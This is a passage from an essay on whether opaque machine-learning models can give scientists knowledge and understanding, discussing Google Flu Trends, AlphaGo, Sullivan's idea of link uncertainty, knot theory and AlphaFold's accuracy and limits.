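Some writers have suggested that people could do without such reasons. In his 2008 essay "The End of Theory", Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that with enough data, correlation is sufficient and scientists no longer need to propose and test models. He pointed to Google, which could translate between languages without understanding them. He also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied that he had never said this and disagreed with it.

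In the same year Google began estimating how many Americans had flu from what people searched for. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official measurements of the disease. With so many terms, some were bound to match by luck. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance, about 50 would match. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which matched because the basketball and flu seasons both fall in winter. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues reported that the service had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

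In 2017, Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo argued more generally that a bigger database contains more meaningless correlations, and that people can't tell from the data alone which ones these are. They used results from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about the regularities that must appear in any large enough collection, even a random one.

Anderson was right that a program can predict well without anyone having written down a theory. Language models have since provided much better evidence of this than his own examples did. But their developers still rely on assumptions, for instance when they choose a kind of network because they expect it to learn useful patterns.

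By 2017 neural networks had changed the debate. David Weinberger, an American writer on technology, argued that machines do have models of the world but that these may be too complicated for anyone to understand. He called the knowledge in them "alien", and suggested that people may have to get used to machines justifying knowledge in ways no human can follow. He discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go with moves that baffled experts.

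People are justified in trusting AlphaGo's moves because they have seen it win, so it seems wrong to say that the machine provides the justification in such cases. The word "alien" also blurs the difference between what nobody has understood yet and what nobody ever could. Go players have learned from programs like AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. The players also tried new moves more often, and those moves got better.

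### Learning why from an opaque model

A player can copy a good move without knowing why it works, and a scientist who relies on a model may be in the same position. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity, keeps scientists from understanding the world with a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

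One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of people live on a grid, and each person moves if too few of their neighbours are the same kind. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Someone can learn from the model how segregation might arise, even if they don't know how it was coded. To learn whether segregation did arise this way in a real city, they need evidence about that city, and reading the code wouldn't help.

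Sullivan applies the same idea to neural networks. One network identified skin cancer from photographs about as well as dermatologists did. Doctors already had plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the link was strong. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Its developers suggested that hormones before birth might shape faces, but they had little evidence that the network was detecting such an effect. Critics suggested it was detecting glasses, make-up and camera angle instead. Both networks were opaque, but only the skin cancer network could plausibly help people understand its subject.

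Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected that this works only for a weak sense of understanding. To explain something with a network, they argued, scientists need to understand the network as well. The skin cancer example partly supports them. The network's success confirms that photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis, but a dermatologist who wants to know which signs it uses, and why those signs go with cancer, has to find out some other way. Sullivan is still right that looking inside the network wouldn't be enough. Delavari's team found possible signs of sex in retinas by studying a network, but they had to measure other people's eyes to learn whether the signs were real.

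Duede argued in 2023 that opacity is harmless when scientists use a network only to suggest hypotheses. His examples include a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians who study knots. The mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's *signature*, a whole number that comes from algebra, and certain geometric measurements. A network learned to predict the signature from the measurements much better than chance, so there was probably a connection. The researchers then found that three of the measurements affected its predictions far more than the rest. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, which was false. They revised it and proved the new version themselves.

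The theorem would still be true if the network had been completely unreliable, because nobody used its predictions as evidence in the proof. Duede's argument doesn't cover a hospital that treats patients based on a prediction, and he doesn't claim that it does. But even a harmless suggestion from a network may affect which questions scientists ask next.

In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI may produce more while understanding less. Scientists may think they understand something because a model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. They may also treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its developers' choices and the gaps in its data.

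Some experimental evidence supports the first of these worries. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. People rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher if they had heard that scientists understood it, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. This makes it plausible that a scientist could mistake a model's success for her own understanding. Messeri and Crockett warned that this could happen, but they didn't measure how often it does.

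### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good test of these arguments because scientists use it widely. It predicts the shapes of proteins, long chains of amino acids that fold inside cells. A protein's shape largely determines what it can do, but measuring one shape can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind and its partners later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as people had measured.

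Nobody can follow how the network gets from a chain to a shape, but biologists have most of the evidence that Durán and Formanek ask for, including blind tests and many later measurements. AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which is usually a good guide to that part's accuracy. It seems reasonable to say that biologists know the approximate shapes of many proteins that nobody has measured.

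Biologists who rely on AlphaFold don't know every detail of a protein's shape. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data. Many matched very closely, but about 10 percent of those with the highest confidence contained substantial errors. The team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses, which Duede considers a safe use. A biologist who tests a predicted shape in the laboratory doesn't need to know where it came from. But a biologist who sorts through a million predictions by computer can't test each one, so she depends on AlphaFold's record of accuracy.

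That record is less helpful for proteins unlike those in nature. AlphaFold 3, a later version, also predicts where other molecules attach to a protein. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered proteins so that a molecule should no longer attach in its usual place. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often predicted that it would attach there anyway. They seem to have relied partly on similar proteins in their training data that had the molecule in that position.

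Sullivan's argument also fits AlphaFold quite well. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded a protein and found that it could refold correctly on its own, so the chain must contain the information that determines the shape. This gives biologists good reason to expect a real connection between the chain AlphaFold is given and the shape it predicts. They can then use a predicted shape to explain, for example, why a drug fits one protein and not another.

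They can't use it in the same way to explain why the protein folds into that shape. AlphaFold predicts the finished shape and doesn't show how the chain gets there. When newspapers announced in 2020 that it had solved the protein folding problem, readers could easily have thought that scientists now understood folding, the kind of mistake Messeri and Crockett describe. But the network may contain part of an explanation. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could often pick out the better of several candidate shapes even without the information about related proteins that it normally uses. They proposed that it had learned an approximation of the physical energy that makes some shapes more stable than others. If they are right, biologists might one day extract that approximation from the parameters and learn something about folding from it.
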